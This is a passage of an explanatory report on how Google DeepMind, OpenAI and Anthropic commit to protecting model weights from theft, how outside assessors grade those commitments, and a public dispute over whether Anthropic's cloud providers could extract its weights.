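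According to the contents list of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the chapter on those mitigations has sections on model training, safeguards while the model is running, monitoring after launch, control of AI systems and access for trusted users. None of the section headings mentions protecting model weights. The report also has sections on independent external testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. This partly answers the GovAI researcher's complaint about outside involvement, but such testing doesn't check whether someone could steal the model.

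Argon doesn't appear to have reached the thresholds that call for levels 3 and 4. Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. Parts of the research are becoming automated, but humans remain involved.

thezvi found the presentation of the thresholds sloppy and confusing. He also worries about the growing use of overall judgements, in which a company runs many tests and then decides how the results look. This works if the company has a strong safety culture, he argues, but fails if its leaders only want to appear safe. He considers the major developers' practical decisions reasonable so far, but adds that "no one is willing to commit to anything".

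Google has since announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which is better than Argon at finding and fixing security flaws. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) reports that, without guardrails, Carbon scored 88.2 per cent on a test of finding vulnerabilities in real software and 54.8 per cent on a test of determining whether attackers could exploit them. These scores alone don't show whether Carbon has crossed the cyber threshold, which depends on how much additional harm attackers could cause. Google is initially limiting access to selected cyber defenders. This reduces the risk of misuse by customers, but it makes protecting the model's weights well more important, because a thief would gain a model that most attackers could not get legitimately.

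### OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum

OpenAI organises its requirements by type of control rather than by attacker. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the controls for models at the "High" threshold include layered defences, restricted access, secure software development and independent audits. OpenAI doesn't assign these controls to a RAND level. Some of them overlap with RAND's benchmarks, which also restrict who can reach the weights, but a company could restrict access enough to stop an amateur and still be vulnerable to a criminal syndicate. That version listed no controls for the more dangerous "Critical" threshold, but OpenAI said it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard.

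The Frontier Model Forum, whose founders include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, publishes technical reports on how developers can manage severe risks. Google DeepMind cites these reports, along with OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's policy, as part of the wider discussion that informed its own framework. The Forum's reports are guidance that can help developers agree on what good security looks like. A member commits itself to a RAND level only by adopting it in its own policy, and even then the firmness of the commitment depends on the policy's details, as Google's acceptance rule shows.

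## Do outside assessors find that the commitments are met?

Outside assessors can judge what AI developers have promised, but they can say very little about whether the security works. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on safety but doesn't assess how well they protect model weights, because the companies rarely disclose enough. One detailed public accusation of a broken commitment concerns Anthropic's cloud providers. Whether the accusation is correct depends on an ambiguous definition in Anthropic's policy and on facts about data centres that outsiders can't check.

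### What an outsider can see

An assessor could try to answer three questions about a developer's security commitments:

- Is the policy well written? Anyone can read it and see whether the company names the attackers it means to stop, sets measurable requirements and identifies who makes the decisions.
- Did the company follow its own procedures? To answer this, an assessor needs internal records, such as test results and approvals.
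- Would the security stop the attackers named in the policy? This takes access to the company's systems, and probably an attempt to break into them.

A company may have excellent security despite a vague policy, or may follow every step of a precise policy and still approve a system that a criminal group could enter. The absence of any known theft doesn't prove much either, because copying the weights leaves the originals in place and the company may never notice.

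Outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' own summaries. Anthropic, for example, published a report on its ASL-3 protections with sections on attackers, access controls, monitoring, resources and audits. Readers of such a report can learn that a control exists, but they can't test it.

Companies have a good reason to withhold some details from the public. If Anthropic published the exact transfer rate that sets off an alarm, a thief could avoid the alarm by copying the weights just below that rate. But a company can show an auditor in confidence what it can't safely publish, so the need for secrecy doesn't explain a lack of independent checks.

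### Grades for the written policies

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For its index, staff collect public documents and companies' survey answers, and a panel of seven outside experts assigns grades in six domains. The overall score is an average on the American scale, where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C. The summer 2026 edition uses evidence up to 3 June, before Anthropic released version 3.4 of its policy and announced that it had reached the automated research threshold.

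The index comes closest to assessing weight security in its Safety Frameworks domain, where the experts consider how each company says it will control access to its models. The Future of Life Institute can't verify these statements and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

Zach Stein-Perlman's website AI Lab Watch (2025) scored security more directly, in a category called "Prep for extreme security". The table compares those scores with the grades in the latest index and in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

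| Rating | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, overall, winter 2025 | 2.67 | 2.08 | 2.31 |
| AI Safety Index, overall, summer 2026 | 2.66 | 2.01 | 2.28 |
| AI Safety Index, Safety Frameworks, winter 2025 | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| AI Safety Index, Safety Frameworks, summer 2026 | B- | C | C+ |
| AI Lab Watch, preparation for extreme security, July 2025 | 3% | 5% | 0% |

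The experts said Google uses RAND's levels soundly, but they gave it a lower Safety Frameworks grade than OpenAI, which doesn't use the levels. They objected that Google doesn't make clear who decides, has no audit mechanism and has in effect dropped its earlier commitments to pause. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell how much the RAND levels helped Google's grade.

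Anthropic's grade rose. The experts considered its framework the most detailed and praised its provisions for outside review, although one thought its retreat from a unilateral pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Small changes between editions mean little, because the panel gained a member and each grade is the average of only a few opinions.

The criticism about pausing matters for weight security because a developer can pause when its security isn't ready. According to the experts, none of the developers has to apply its rules strictly if competitors don't follow similar practices. OpenAI does attach conditions that outsiders could partly check. It may adjust its safeguards in response to other companies' models only if the overall risk of severe harm doesn't increase, it publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than those companies'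 safeguards.

In its evidence for the winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute also noted that the three companies gave few specifics about their security measures. Anthropic clearly defined which attackers ASL-3 covers, but stated its measures as broad outcomes, without "actionable and measurable protocols". OpenAI gave only illustrative examples of controls. Google named RAND levels but didn't list the measures needed to reach them, because it expected those measures to change substantially.

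SaferAI also graded the written policies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. A company scores zero on a criterion if its policy doesn't mention the principle, and 100 per cent for exemplary implementation (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025). Anthropic came first with 35 per cent, and the lowest score was 8 per cent. These scores don't measure how likely a company is to prevent the theft of its model weights.

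Some assessment criteria concern security. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) includes scores for whether a company pairs its risk thresholds with "containment" thresholds, meaning required levels of control over access to a model. Five companies scored between 5 and 63 per cent. A policy that uses RAND's levels should do fairly well here, because it pairs each capability threshold with a numbered security level. But a company can earn the points by writing the pairing down, without showing that it meets the required level.

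Anthropic's score of 3 per cent from AI Lab Watch doesn't show that it broke its policy, because a developer could be poorly prepared for extreme security and still meet a more modest standard such as ASL-3.

### The argument over Anthropic's cloud providers

Oliver Habryka, in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, tried to answer the harder question of whether a developer's security was as good as it had promised. Habryka runs the online forum LessWrong, where he published the argument in late 2025. He reasoned as follows:

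1. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams. It didn't exempt teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. All three companies offer Anthropic's Claude models through their cloud services, so many of their data centres hold copies of the weights.
3. If a senior executive at one of these companies approved a theft, its espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. It could alter the access logs, for example, or divert a new copy of Claude to a different machine.
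4. A competent team with such access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

Habryka inferred the second step from the many regions where the cloud services offer Claude. For the fourth step, he cited an Anthropic paper on what data centres would need to keep weights secret even from someone with physical access. He wrote that most of those measures are not yet standard practice.

He didn't think a theft was likely. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable espionage team at about 50 per cent, and the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6 per cent. But he argued that Anthropic had promised protection against a class of attackers, whether or not they had a strong motive. He doubted that the shortfall was especially reckless, and was mainly concerned about whether the policy meant anything.

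#### Does the policy cover cloud providers?

The first step depends on two exclusions in the ASL-3 standard. One covers the ten or so non-state groups that can develop new attacks on unknown software flaws. Habryka replied that a team inside the data centre wouldn't need such an attack, and that a list including Amazon and Google would be hard to limit to about ten groups. The first objection is weaker because the exclusion depends on what a group can do, not on the method it uses in a particular theft.

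The other exclusion covers "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines by their access to "systems that process model weights". A technician at an Amazon data centre might have that access, but it's unclear whether the technician counts as an insider. Habryka thought the word meant Anthropic's staff, and at most its contractors too, and the policy's list of attackers does refer to "internal employees". He argued that if anyone with access counted as an insider, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to a rival's chief executive without breaking its policy.

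Another part of version 2.2 supports his reading. It required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment, which might have different safeguards. That requirement would achieve much less if it excluded every partner employee with access to the machines.

#### How Anthropic's staff replied

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections applied in all cloud environments and that Anthropic had made no exceptions. Habryka then asked whether the cloud providers would be unable to extract the weights even with support from their own executives. Clinton answered that the May 2025 change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

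A second Anthropic employee agreed that the threat was out of scope, and found that a definition by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, seemed to support a broad reading of "insider threats". The employee also argued that theft by a large technology company would add little risk, because the main danger from models at this level came from individuals and small terrorist groups.

Later in the discussion, the same employee said that "sophisticated insiders" had meant only people with authorised access to the weights themselves. The employee didn't know why the policy referred to systems that process the weights. Under this definition, a data centre worker who can reach a machine but isn't authorised to access the weights is not exempt, so Anthropic has to be highly protected against that worker. The employee's impression was that it was, but they weren't familiar with all the details of how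 Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

#### Could a cloud provider extract the weights?

If the narrower definition is right, the dispute is mainly about the fourth step. One commenter defended cloud security by citing Amazon's Nitro system, which gives no Amazon employee, however senior, a way to access customers' data. The security firm NCC Group had reviewed the system and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections.

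Both could be right, because a system might give administrators no way to log in and still leak data to someone who tampers with the machine. The review concerned Amazon's system, so it doesn't show how well Google or Microsoft could resist the same attack.

Habryka's reading of the policy is more persuasive than his conclusion that Anthropic was probably in breach. He gives reasons to think a cloud provider could extract the weights, but doesn't demonstrate it. Anthropic also promised only to be highly protected against "most attackers' attempts", so it might claim to meet the standard even if one unusually well-placed company could succeed. That would be a weak defence, though, because the policy is meant to protect the weights and cloud providers run the machines that hold them.

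The exchange does show that the standard was too ambiguous for an outsider to audit. Habryka estimated that the broad definition would exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people, but he had expected 50 to 100. The second Anthropic employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and promised to push for clearer wording or a revision. The question still matters because Anthropic still uses its ASL-3 protections as a minimum for more dangerous models.

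### What checks the companies accept

Anthropic has accepted two kinds of outside review. In one, a third party checks roughly once a year whether the company followed the procedures in its policy, without judging the outcome. The reviewer might confirm that Anthropic published its Risk Reports on time and that the right people approved them. Anthropic could pass this review even if a cloud provider's employee were able to steal its model weights.

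Anthropic must also have its Risk Reports reviewed externally under certain conditions. These reviews can go further because the reviewer can challenge the company's reasoning. METR did this with access to unredacted evidence, but its review covered how much AI was speeding up research. A similar review of weight security would need unredacted evidence about the controls and attempts to defeat them.

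Anthropic also has a stricter internal rule for decisions that depend heavily on comparisons with competitors. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must explicitly approve these decisions. This makes it harder for the chief executive to excuse weak protection by pointing to a rival, but it gives outsiders no additional evidence.

OpenAI lists independent audits among its security controls. Its internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, but the company's leaders can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decision. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the group. The institute also recommends an independent audit for Google, which promises penetration tests in its framework but not an outside judgement on whether a model has reached the security level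 recommended for it.

A penetration test is useful evidence that a company meets a RAND level only if the testers resemble the attackers that level is meant to stop. By RAND's rough limits, one capable tester working for several weeks with $10,000 represents an attacker at OC2. To support a claim to SL3, a company would need closer to ten experienced professionals working for several months with $1 million, plus a separate test in which someone with an employee's access tries to steal the weights. A large developer could afford that. A realistic test of SL4 would take 100 specialists, a year and the resources of a state, which a company could hardly arrange without government help. Even if those testers failed, the result would show only that they didn't find a way in.

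In a 2025 study of compliance regimes in other high-risk industries, RAND described four elements it considers necessary, including security requirements, verification and enforcement. AI developers have mostly worked on security requirements, which they write themselves, and they also decide how much verification to accept. RAND treats verification and enforcement as separate elements because an outside reviewer can do little about a failed check unless someone has the power to enforce the rules.

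Some enforcement is starting to come from the law. The Future of Life Institute lists statutes in California, New York and Illinois that require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, though not all of these statutes are in force yet. The European Union's code of practice also asks its signatories to name the attackers they intend to stop and to include measures against insider threats.

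Under the American statutes, breaking a promise could be illegal, but this depends heavily on what the company promised. Google's framework allows it to judge security below the recommended level to be adequate, so doing so wouldn't violate the framework. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework separately from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so even a clear failure to meet the policy's security standard wouldn't necessarily break the law.
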